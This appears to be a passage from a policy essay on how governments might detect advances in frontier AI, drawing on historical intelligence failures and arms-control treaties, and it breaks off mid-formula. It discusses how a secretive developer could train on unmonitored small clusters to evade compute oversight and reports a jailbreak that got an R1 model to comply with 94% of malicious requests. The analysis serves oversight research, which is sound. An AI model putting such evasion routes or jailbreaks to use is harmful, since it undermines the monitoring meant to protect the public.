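Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments learn about frontier AI through semi-structured interviews, which combine a fixed set of questions with room to follow up. *The Closing Window* lists interview programmes as one option for tracking capabilities. It also suggests permanent on-site inspectors, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants.

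An interviewer looking for a new method could ask people on several teams the same questions every few months, such as which result surprised them and which project has received more chips since the last interview. If members of three teams independently mention the same project, officials have a good reason to ask for its records, even if the company hasn't decided that the project is important or trained a finished model with it.

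Staff accounts of what they did are more useful than their estimates of its effect. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Yet METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Staff may have overestimated their gains, or saved time on work that was not holding the research back. The trend in their estimates may be more informative than the level, because staff had reported a gain half as large with an earlier model a few months before. Even that comparison relies on informal polls and assumes that similar people answered both times.

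A company that hosts outside assessors can also restrict which employees they talk to. Apollo may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI first. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This should keep rumours out of the reports, but a researcher who wants to tell Apollo something embarrassing to OpenAI knows that OpenAI will hear about it.

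Some researchers will not report an important discovery because they do not yet know it is important. An interviewer who visited the inventors of the transformer in 2017 might have accurately reported that they had built a better translation system. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and nobody had yet trained a large one. A company's decision to spend heavily on scaling up an idea is easier to spot than the idea's importance, so interviewers should ask about both.

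### Employees who come forward

A whistleblower doesn't need the company's permission, but the law mostly protects people who report danger or wrongdoing. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or a violation of the law. EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for reports.

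An engineer who told a regulator about a much better way to train models would probably be disclosing a trade secret. The engineer's legal protection would be uncertain, because such a method is neither a danger in itself nor a breach of the rules. Legislators could fix this by protecting confidential reports to a named office about major changes in capability or method. They would have to define "major", and the office would receive many tips about ideas that later fail.

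Legal protection also may not be enough to make people feel safe. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Korbak had publicly defended the company's architecture in the argument about Astra, so he did not criticize the company by reflex. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals, but employees who believe Balesni's account will be less likely to talk.

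### Developers that report to nobody

A government can't count on any of these channels at a foreign company, or at a domestic one it doesn't know about, but it can still observe a good deal from outside.

| What is visible | How an observer finds it | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and supply-chain records | Smuggled chips, and what any chip is running |
| Data centres | Satellite and infrared images, electricity use | Whether the work is AI training |
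| Rented computing | Cloud companies' billing records | Work on private machines or split between providers |
| Papers and released models | Reading and testing them | Unpublished methods and unreleased models |
| Researchers | Publications and job changes | What they are working on now |

Physical signs are most useful for finding large projects. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a figure of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for training BLOOM, a large model in Hooker's comparisons. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings use. A much larger site stands out, but an observer can't tell from its power use alone whether it is training AI or running climate simulations. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms.

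Cloud companies can see more. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

An unpublished method may leave no physical trace, since a company can try it in the same building and on the same chips, but the people involved are harder to hide. *The Closing Window* argues that so few researchers can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. If a productive group suddenly stops publishing, that might also be a clue, although companies sometimes stop for commercial reasons. If AI takes over more of the research, a secret programme will need fewer recruits and these clues will become weaker.

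### The surprise of DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people outside the field had never heard of DeepSeek, although most of the information an observer needed was already public.

In February 2024 DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used to train R1. On 20 November it released a public web preview, R1-Lite, which it claimed matched OpenAI's o1-preview on difficult mathematics tests. In late December it released DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, with a long technical report that gave the number of chip-hours used in training and mentioned that V3 had learned from a model in the R1 series.

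Observers could have known in November that DeepSeek had a reasoning model, but they could only guess how it worked until the R1 paper made the full recipe public.

Much of the surprise was about how little time and money DeepSeek seemed to have needed. R1 appeared just over four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and anyone could download it. The widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million was the price of V3's chip-hours at $2 each. DeepSeek had stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Amodei argued at the time that V3 was the real innovation, that people should have noticed it a month earlier, and that its cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. On his account, specialists had expected this fast progress, but investors saw it as a sharp break.

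The main official evaluation came eight months later, in September 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. It found that the DeepSeek models lagged, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity. It also found them less secure. With a common jailbreaking technique, an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

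The results don't show that the alarm in January was mistaken. Some of the American models were much newer than the original R1, so the comparison doesn't show how close R1 was to the frontier when it came out. A test in January against the best models available at the time would have been more useful. CAISI also belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival's product, although outsiders could check much of its work because the model weights were public.

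DeepSeek is also an easy case, because the company published its methods and gave away its models. Outsiders could have avoided the surprise by reading its papers and trying the preview. A company that kept its methods secret and used its best model only internally would have given them much less warning.

### Training on clusters nobody monitors

*The Closing Window* describes a hypothetical international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold and moves all large clusters of AI chips into monitored sites. Smaller clusters stay outside. If methods keep improving, a secretive developer could eventually do dangerous training on these smaller clusters, and inspectors at the large sites would not see it.

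A rough calculation shows how long this might take. The European Commission's example of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 370,000 chip-hours gives a realistic speed for an H100. At that speed, 100 chips running for a year would perform

100 × 8,760 × (6.5 × 10^23 ÷ 370,000) ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

If a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP today, that requirement would have to fall about 650-fold before this cluster could meet it with a year of computing. That drop would take nearly six years if efficiency improves threefold a year, about three years and seven months at sixfold, and 19 months at sixtyfold, the highest estimate the paper cites.

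The calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving and that the gains carry over to small training runs. The second assumption is doubtful if the transformer's advantage, which grew with scale, is typical. The developer must also invent or obtain the best methods, and the trained model must be dangerous without much inference compute. *The Closing Window* concedes that large-scale inference might need clusters that inspectors already watch. Governments could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters or restrict research into better methods, though both become more intrusive as the compute requirement falls. They could not easily reverse that fall, since nobody can withdraw a published algorithm.

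### Whether a state could see a rival's decisive advance

Some proposals for preventing war over AI depend on rivals seeing each other's progress. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected such sabotage.

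Deterrence of this kind requires the rival to detect the project before it succeeds. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor indicators, because a state watching them could miss an advance in algorithms. He cites the surprise over R1 as a warning. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also doubt that states could see each other's progress clearly enough.

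Supporters reasonably answer that a bid for dominance would probably need huge data centres, even if the first idea did not, and that spies can steal messages and documents that no satellite could reveal. Detection also doesn't have to be certain, because a state may hold back if it merely fears that somebody will notice. The argument is strongest if a decisive advance takes a long time and a lot of compute, and much weaker if a new method can produce a decisive lead within months using an ordinary-looking data centre.

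Interpreting the evidence is harder than getting it. METR had Anthropic's cooperation, internal data and eleven weeks, and it still would not have been surprised if the true speed-up had been as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. A foreign intelligence service would have stolen fragments, and its target might plant false ones.

Mistakes could also do serious harm. Suppose one rival project in 50 is a bid for dominance, and an intelligence service detects 90% of these but wrongly raises the alarm about 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 projects, it would correctly identify 18 and falsely accuse 49, so only about 27% of its alarms would be real. These numbers are invented, but the problem remains whenever real bids are rare. A regulator who receives an alarm can ask the company more questions, while a state that relies on sabotage may feel it has to act before it can find out whether the alarm is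 real.

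## Intelligence assessments that missed new weapon designs

New weapons have often surprised intelligence services, which have also warned of weapons that did not exist. Declassified files and participants' accounts show how both kinds of error happened. For each case, it helps to ask what analysts counted or assumed, what evidence they had, who doubted it and why, and what proved true.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

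The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Thirteen months earlier, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, had given mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The test came about ten months before the first date and almost four years before the second.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces much of the error to estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. The CIA's analysts, who included nuclear physicists and engineers from the American wartime bomb project, had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but Soviet security left them almost nothing to read. They turned to things they could measure from outside, such as industrial capacity, facility size and ore supply. The United States had a near-monopoly on high-grade ore,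 which is at least 50% uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore containing 1 or 2%. Relying on prewar geological surveys, the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide already available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve.

Better evidence came from Germany in December 1946, when a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone, had started making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. According to further reports, the Soviets required 30 tons a month, and the calcium had to be so pure that the factory needed to distil it.

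In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt recalls that he and his fellow analysts looked for an innocent use for 30 tons a month of distilled calcium. German industry had used about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium during the war, mainly in radio tubes, and American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic purposes. Nobody had an ordinary use for so much distilled calcium, but it was very good for turning uranium compounds into metal for reactors. In July 1947 a source inside the factory provided shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Elektrostal, near Moscow. According to the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent*, analysts had already used letters home to trace Nikolaus Riehl, a leading German uranium specialist, to the same town.

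Calcium on this scale could produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, which would use up the 2,200 tons in about three years. In June 1947, the analysts reported that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but that the known reserves could not support such a project. Lowenhaupt later called this "hubris", because nobody had considered that Soviet engineers might be planning with full information and that the American ore figures might be too low. The Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals by 1946.

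The ore figures rose in 1948 after further talks with geologists. The CIA raised its forecast of the most bombs the Soviet Union could build by 1955 to 20 or 50, depending on when the first one was ready. It did not change its forecast date for the first bomb, although the supposed shortage of uranium had been one of the main reasons for expecting it late.

#### The right pace from the wrong start

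Steury also blames the analysts for basing their timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project. That timetable left out the help the Soviets got from spies, German scientists and published American reports, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

The American timetable was nevertheless accurate for one important stage. The United States took about 31 months to go from its first reactor, in December 1942, to its first bomb test, in July 1945. The CIA's report of June 1947 assumed that the Soviets had at most a very small reactor running by then and, in the worst case, would match the American pace. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the report called the "absolute lower limit". But the first Soviet reactor had started on 25 December 1946, and the bomb test followed 32 months later. The worst case was therefore close to what happened, though its assumed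 starting date was about five months too late. The larger error was to treat that case as improbable and expect the bomb in 1953.

The analysts were also unsure which kind of reactor the Soviets would use. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, and the choice was between heavy water and very pure graphite. A memorandum in the National Security Archive describes "definite proof" of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. According to the memorandum, if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The evidence about heavy water was sound, but as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains, the CIA did not know that the Soviets had chosen graphite reactors to produce their plutonium.

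The calcium could have helped here too. Graphite reactors tolerate fewer impurities than heavy-water ones, and the Soviet specifications were strict enough for graphite. Lowenhaupt finds it odd that nobody inferred a graphite reactor from this. He supposes, because the Americans used equally pure uranium in both kinds of reactor, the analysts assumed the Soviets might do the same.

#### Who else was wrong, and what worked

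Scientists outside the CIA did little better. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes one assessment that predicted a Soviet bomb around 1951. The physicist Arthur Compton, who had directed a major wartime laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb until at least 1952 and that he would not be surprised if they had none before 1970.

After the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the agency had based its ore estimates entirely on geological reasoning. He blamed the analysis more than the collection of evidence. Lowenhaupt judges the estimates less harshly, because he and his colleagues had correctly concluded from the calcium that the Soviets were working towards a plutonium bomb, and their figures for reactor capacity were fairly close. Both men have a point, since the CIA understood much of the programme but still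 gave the president a badly wrong date for the bomb.

The Air Force detected the test using air filters on routine flights, which it had started only that spring (Burr, 2009). On 3 September, an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust, which laboratories later identified as debris from a plutonium bomb. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. The alert was useful because scientists could test the samples, whereas the uranium estimates had offered no such check. Even so, on 20 September CIA analysts produced a paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

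### Iraq's return to an abandoned method

Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, so a country has to enrich it. In *electromagnetic separation*, a machine called a calutron accelerates a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the machine can collect the two separately. The Manhattan Project used this method for its first bomb material, but had serious trouble scaling it up. By the 1980s, specialists expected a country that wanted a bomb to use a more modern method, such as centrifuges.

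After the Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had built its programme around calutrons. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, call the failure to consider this method a major error by national intelligence agencies, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and independent experts. They estimate that the whole nuclear weapons programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and cost $5–10 billion over ten years.

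#### Why the usual checks missed it

The IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research site. Iraq developed several generations of calutrons there without declaring them. The agency could have called for a special inspection, but it had never conducted one, and no government had supplied evidence that would justify one in Iraq.

Export controls did not help either. A calutron needs magnets, vacuum equipment, machine tools and electronics, all of which an ordinary research laboratory could buy. Iraq ordered huge iron magnet parts from a European foundry, left rough so they would not arouse suspicion, and finished them at home. A Los Angeles Times (1991) article observed that the nuclear powers had been watching the most advanced uranium enrichment methods, while Iraq had returned to the first one that worked.

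Experts also judged the calutron by its performance in the 1940s. Iraq started with unclassified American data, then added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-aided manufacturing. It designed the machines to run more than half the time, an improvement the experts had not considered. Electricity was cheap in Iraq, which had large hydroelectric plants that often stood idle, so the machines' power use, another obvious objection, was less of a problem.

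There may have been an early warning in 1979. Gsponer and Hurni (1995), in *Iraq's calutrons*, describe signs that year of a definite Iraqi interest in the technology at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Gsponer (2001), in *Iraq's calutrons*, writes that the news of 1991 confirmed what he had concluded in 1979. This is his own account, and interest in a technology is weaker evidence than a decision to build it. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they began exploring the method in 1982, after Israel bombed their reactor.

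#### How inspectors found it

During the war, American planners identified a large plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, as a possible centrifuge or missile factory. A pilot who had been diverted from another mission hit it with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. The Americans concluded the plant was important and destroyed it in a much larger raid without knowing what it was for.

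The first UN team ruled out centrifuges and missiles. The electricity supply stood out because more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers fed a single building. Around the same time, a defector claimed to have worked as an engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project, and observers saw trucks moving large round objects that might have been parts of magnets.

Iraq kept the inspectors away from the objects until 28 June 1991, when a team arrived unannounced at a military compound near Fallujah. Guards refused to let the team in but allowed some team members to climb a water tower inside the fence. From there they saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Other inspectors drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. Under pressure from the UN, Iraq then admitted to its enrichment programmes. Even then, some experts found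 it hard to believe that Iraq had relied so heavily on calutrons.

#### How close Iraq was

Iraq had designed Tarmiya's main building for 70 separators, which would have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Eight were working when the war began, and they were far from full performance. Davis and Kay give figures for one machine whose beam current was approaching 100 milliamps, for 15 to 25% of the time. The design called for 150 milliamps for 55% of the time. On average, the machine was therefore delivering roughly

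(100 × 0.15) ÷ (150 × 0.55) ≈ 18%

of its planned current at the lower end, and 30% at the upper end.

Iraq declared that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 4%. This contained about 24 grams of uranium-235, compared with at least 13.5 kilograms in one year's planned output. Davis and Kay thought that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, but did not know whether it could have made all 70 machines work as designed.

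The surprise immediately led some people to overestimate Iraq's progress. The Los Angeles Times reported in July 1991 that knowledgeable people believed Iraq would have tested a bomb before the end of that year without the war. Based on the inspectors' figures, Iraq probably would not have had the material for one by then.

### Reports that experts called impossible

Analysts of the Soviet bomb and the Iraqi programme were misled partly by what they chose to count. In other cases, analysts received a fairly accurate description of a new weapon, but their own technical experts rejected it.

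#### Japan's oxygen torpedo

The Type 93 torpedo, which historians later nicknamed the Long Lance, burned kerosene with pure oxygen instead of the compressed air used in ordinary torpedoes. According to the National WWII Museum's *Type 93 “Long Lance” Torpedo Gyroscope*, it carried more than 1,000 pounds of explosive at up to 49 knots. It also had a far longer range than American torpedoes.

In 1940, an informant described the torpedo to Henri Smith-Hutton, the American naval attaché in Tokyo. The Tides of History (2019), a history blog, adds that the informant had visited a Japanese destroyer on a school trip. Smith-Hutton had taught him how to estimate a torpedo's width, and he estimated about 25 inches. The Americans had assumed 21, and the true figure was 24. A crew member had also boasted that the torpedo used only oxygen.

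Naval intelligence passed on the report and vouched for the source. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which developed American torpedoes, dismissed it. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the bureau did so because it did not believe that Japan could have a better torpedo than the United States and because it considered compressed oxygen too dangerous to use. The concern about oxygen was reasonable, because Japan had given up its own first attempt in 1918 after repeated explosions, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

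Japan resumed work on oxygen torpedoes after a naval officer visiting Britain in 1926 overheard that two new British battleships would carry them. The British torpedoes actually used oxygen-enriched air, but the mistaken report helped lead to the Japanese weapon. When the Americans received an accurate report of that weapon, they refused to believe it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Solomons Campaign* (2009), American commanders made tactical errors throughout nearly all of the fighting around the Solomon Islands because they did not know the torpedo's range.

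#### Germany's V-2 rocket

British experts faced a similar problem in 1943, when agents and aerial photographs indicated that Germany was developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. British military rockets burned cordite, a solid fuel, and a cordite rocket able to reach London would have had to be enormous. Some specialists imagined a weapon weighing 60 tons or more, with a warhead of up to 10 tons.

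The assumption about fuel led people to opposite mistakes. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, thought the objects in the photographs were probably a hoax because such a rocket seemed so impractical. Others accepted the photographs as genuine and feared a warhead about ten times as heavy as the real one. The V-2 burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, weighed about 13 tons and carried roughly one ton of explosive.

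British engineers had experimented with liquid fuel during the war, but the government's leading rocket experts worked with cordite. R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the Air Ministry, gave more weight to the German evidence. By the summer of 1944, intercepted messages and wreckage from a test rocket that had come down in Sweden had helped him work out the V-2's approximate size. The first V-2s hit London that September.

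#### The Soviet titanium submarine

In 1969 people walking beside the Neva in Leningrad noticed a small, streamlined submarine at a shipyard. Western analysts first took it for a diesel boat because the yard had previously built diesel boats. Herb Lord, a US naval intelligence analyst, became convinced that it was nuclear-powered and had a titanium hull. NATO called the class Alfa.

Titanium is stronger than steel and about a third lighter, so a titanium submarine can dive deeper. Titanium is also not magnetic, which makes the submarine harder to find. Lord's main evidence was photographs of unusually shiny hull sections. Most submarine steel darkens after long exposure to weather, and he had ruled out several other materials. He went back through years of reports on two shipyards and found altered buildings, unfamiliar railway tank cars and growing Soviet production of titanium.

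Other analysts had good reasons to disagree. The Soviet navy usually improved its submarines gradually, with proven technology. Titanium is difficult to weld because air contaminates it, so workers must shield each weld with a gas such as argon. Metallurgists thought that workers could do this for aircraft parts in sealed chambers, but probably not for thick submarine plates in a dirty shipyard. At a meeting that the CIA arranged in 1978, one expert used dozens of published formulae to argue that titanium alloys dissolve in seawater. A few people suggested that the shiny parts were coated with aluminium paint, or that the Soviets had staged the evidence.

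Analysts also set aside reports that the submarine had a crew of 15 to 45. The officers and engineers who worked for Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the US nuclear submarine programme, thought it was impossible to run a nuclear submarine with so few people. The reports looked more plausible after an observer saw workers lowering a rescue sphere into an Alfa. An engineer calculated from the sphere's size that it would hold 37 to 39 men.

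A second panel of outside experts also doubted that the Soviets could produce titanium hulls in series, but by then naval intelligence had enough other evidence to reject the panel's advice. An Alfa exceeded 40 knots underwater in 1979, and the class could dive below the effective range of American anti-submarine weapons. The Navy estimated that the intelligence had saved it $325 million on new torpedo designs.

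The sceptics had correctly identified the difficulties. The first boat took seven or eight years to build, instead of the usual one or two, and it suffered a serious reactor accident at sea. But they wrongly assumed that the Soviets would not go to such lengths to overcome these problems.

### Which innovations analysts notice

Mahnken, in *Uncovering Ways of War*, studied how American intelligence followed foreign military innovation between 1918 and 1941. He found that intelligence agencies tend to monitor established weapons rather than search for new ones. They focus more on technology and methods already used in combat. They are also better at recognising an innovation if their own country is testing something similar.

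The Type 93 fits all three findings. It was still unproven in battle, and the United States had not mastered oxygen propulsion. An American ordnance officer who had seen a working oxygen torpedo would have had less reason to call the Japanese one impossible. The later cases mostly fit as well, since the British rocket specialists knew cordite and American submarine builders used steel.

Iraq's calutrons suggest an addition to the third finding. The United States had used the technology on a very large scale and then abandoned it. Having tried a method is not enough to keep experts alert to it. The experience may even mislead them if they remember why they gave the method up but do not reconsider those reasons after conditions change.

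The case of the Soviet atomic bomb limits how far the findings apply. American intelligence knew that the Soviets were working on a bomb, and the United States had already built one and used it in war, but analysts still got the date of the first Soviet bomb wrong. Familiarity with a weapon can help an agency recognise what a rival is building without helping it much to predict when the rival will succeed.

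Mahnken challenges the view that intelligence on foreign militaries had little influence on American weapons development, and he does not regard the American services of that period as simply incompetent. The torpedo report fits his account, because naval intelligence obtained and delivered it, and the failure was in the technical bureau that received it.

### Weapons that did not exist

During the Cold War, analysts who were more willing to believe in new weapon designs were often wrong, so greater willingness to believe would not correct every error.

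| Alarm | What they had | What they inferred | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bomber gap, mid-1950s | A Moscow fly-past in which some aircraft probably passed twice; estimates of factory capacity | Several hundred Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960, or as many as 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| The missile gap, 1957–1961 | Successful rocket tests, the launch of Sputnik, Soviet boasts | As many as 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s | A US estimate of September 1961 gave 10 to 25 launchers |
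| The beam weapon, 1970s | Satellite photographs of a heavy building and large steel spheres near Semipalatinsk | A particle beam for destroying missiles | A site for testing nuclear rocket engines |
| Submarine detection, 1976 | No evidence of an effective Soviet system that worked without sound | The Soviets might already have deployed one | Some submarines carried wake sensors, but no known system put American missile submarines at risk |

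The first two alarms came from projecting production. Analysts saw that the Soviet Union could build a bomber or a missile, estimated how many its factories could produce, and assumed that it would use most of that capacity. They overestimated the number of missiles partly because they knew too little about the design to appreciate its weaknesses. The first Soviet intercontinental missile had surprised the Americans, but it was huge and slow to prepare for launch, so the Soviets deployed only a handful and waited for a better one.

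President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, and Army and Navy intelligence argued for lower numbers than the Air Force did. The Air Force had an interest in high estimates because they strengthened the case for more American bombers and missiles, but nobody could yet see most of the places where Soviet missiles might be. Photographs settled much of the dispute. U-2 aircraft began flying over Soviet bomber bases in 1956, and American satellites started returning pictures in 1960.

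Photographs of a building at Semipalatinsk convinced George Keegan, who had been head of Air Force intelligence, that the Soviets were close to a beam weapon, and he went public with the claim in 1977. CIA analysts were less sure what the building was for, and many physicists doubted that such a weapon could work. The sceptics were right about the weapon, although the site did contain advanced nuclear technology, which was for rockets. The United States had cancelled its own nuclear rocket programme a few years earlier. As with Iraq's calutrons, it was easy to overlook a rival's continued interest in a technology the Americans had abandoned, but this time the result was a false alarm.

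#### Team B and missing evidence

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts, who became known as Team B, examine the agency's evidence on Soviet strategic forces and write a competing assessment. Team B accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a fair criticism of how some analysts had approached Soviet submarines and the Soviet bomb. The CIA had also underestimated Soviet missile construction in the 1960s, after the missile gap had proved false.

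Team B's reasoning about submarine detection was much weaker. The team knew that the Soviets had spent years trying to detect submarines without using sound. It found no sign of a finished system, and suggested that the Soviets might have one in service that American intelligence had missed. But failed research would have left the same lack of evidence, so there was no basis for choosing between the two explanations. The team also predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as they actually had by then.

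Missing evidence can still justify suspicion when other evidence shows what ought to be there. After inspecting Iraq, Davis and Kay worried about a hidden centrifuge plant. Iraq claimed to have made little progress with centrifuges and handed over few advanced machines, but it had imported enough parts for 10,000 centrifuge motors and enough aluminium tube for 2,500 outer casings. Davis and Kay could compare those purchases with what Iraq had surrendered and ask where the rest was. Team B had no comparable list of purchases for the submarine detector.

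#### Iraq again in 2002

Iraq was later the subject of one of the best-known false alarms. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had bought high-strength aluminium tubes that the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and probably meant for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented.

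After the invasion of 2003, investigators found no active nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. David Kay, who first led the search, had helped uncover the calutrons as an inspector in 1991. He told the Senate in January 2004 that nearly everyone had been wrong, including himself. The 1991 discovery had taught analysts that Iraq could hide a large programme, which made it harder for them to accept that there might no longer be one.

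### The estimates that people forget

These cases cannot show how often intelligence services misjudge new weapons, because historians chose them for their outcomes. Surprises lead to official inquiries, as do false alarms that helped start a war or an arms race. When an analyst correctly rejects an unlikely story, usually nobody revisits the case. The participants who write about their work may also be unrepresentative, because an analyst who spent years defending an unpopular view has a better story to tell if the view proved correct.

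Suppose a weapons bureau receives 200 reports of astonishing foreign inventions over ten years, and four are true. An expert who rejects all of them is right 98% of the time. Historians will mostly write about the four, so their readers may conclude that experts are usually too sceptical. The expert's real failing is that the four errors may matter more than the 196 correct rejections.

How much scepticism is reasonable therefore depends on how hard a claim is to check. The Bureau of Ordnance could have checked the informant's report without redesigning the fleet, by building a small oxygen engine or asking the attaché to find other people who had seen the torpedo. The report included a diameter and a fuel, which gave the Bureau specific details to check. A claim that the Soviets possess an undetectable device gives investigators much less to work with, and checking it can take a lot of resources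 without settling anything.

Selection also affects how people remember whole organisations. The CIA office that misjudged the Soviet bomb wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted entirely to atomic energy. According to Steury, it consistently advised that Soviet moves, however threatening, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Later research has supported that judgement, and a CIA historian considers its calming effect the office's most important contribution in those years. The office got little credit for this advice, and the government abolished it in late 1950, after it had misjudged the Soviet bomb and failed to predict the outbreak of the Korean War.

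## How arms-control treaties dealt with new designs

Treaty negotiators have to define weapons in advance, and they can't correct a definition as easily as an intelligence service can revise an estimate. The definition may stay in force for years while engineers develop new designs. The first American and Soviet agreements on long-range nuclear missiles relied on counting large objects, as most AI rules do today. Negotiators of later treaties also tried to account for changes in quality.

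### The warheads that SALT I did not count

The SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers on each side, which included underground silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles and launch tubes on submarines. Satellites could count silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. As the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains, the agreement restricted the size of silos but did not address warhead numbers.

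The United States was already fitting its missiles with *MIRVs*, sets of warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the American force had stood at 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles since 1967. The launcher totals were the same in November 1978, according to figures the two governments agreed on when they signed the next treaty in 1979. By then, 1,046 of the 1,710 launchers held missiles with MIRVs. Of these, 550 were land-based and carried up to three warheads each, so the ICBM force had grown from 1,054 warheads to as many as 2,154 with no change in the number of launchers.

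The negotiators knew about MIRVs. A US Department of Defense history attributes the Soviet Union's larger launcher allowance partly to America's technological advantage, which included more warheads. Kienenger's *Diverting the Arms Race* uses the phrase "MIRV mistake" for the handling of these weapons between the debates of 1969 and the first round of talks in April 1970, two years before the launcher freeze. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, says a year's delay in starting the talks gave the United States time to test MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The United States had little reason to give up that lead, but the lead didn't last, and by November 1978 the Soviet Union had 704 launchers with MIRVs.

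### Defining a new missile by its measurements

SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, limited each side to 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. Since nobody could see into a closed silo, the treaty used flight tests as evidence of which missiles had them. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted towards the limit. If a test missile went through the manoeuvre for releasing a warhead, the other side could count it as a release even if nothing came off.

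The treaty also allowed each country only one new type of ICBM, which had to be a "light" one. The agreed statements in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* define a new type. A missile was new if it had a different number of stages from existing missiles, or if any stage used solid instead of liquid fuel or the reverse. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%:

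|new value − old value| ÷ old value > 0.05

*Throw-weight* is the weight of the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys. If an existing missile had a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms, its modernised version could have 2,100 but not 2,150.

The 5% limit applied to the one permitted new type only after its twenty-fifth launch, or after its last launch before deployment if that came sooner. Engineers could therefore change the design during development, but could not use the single allowance to introduce a series of different missiles.

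Accuracy was not on the list. Against a hardened target such as a silo, a common measure of a warhead's destructive power is

K = Y^(2/3) ÷ CEP²

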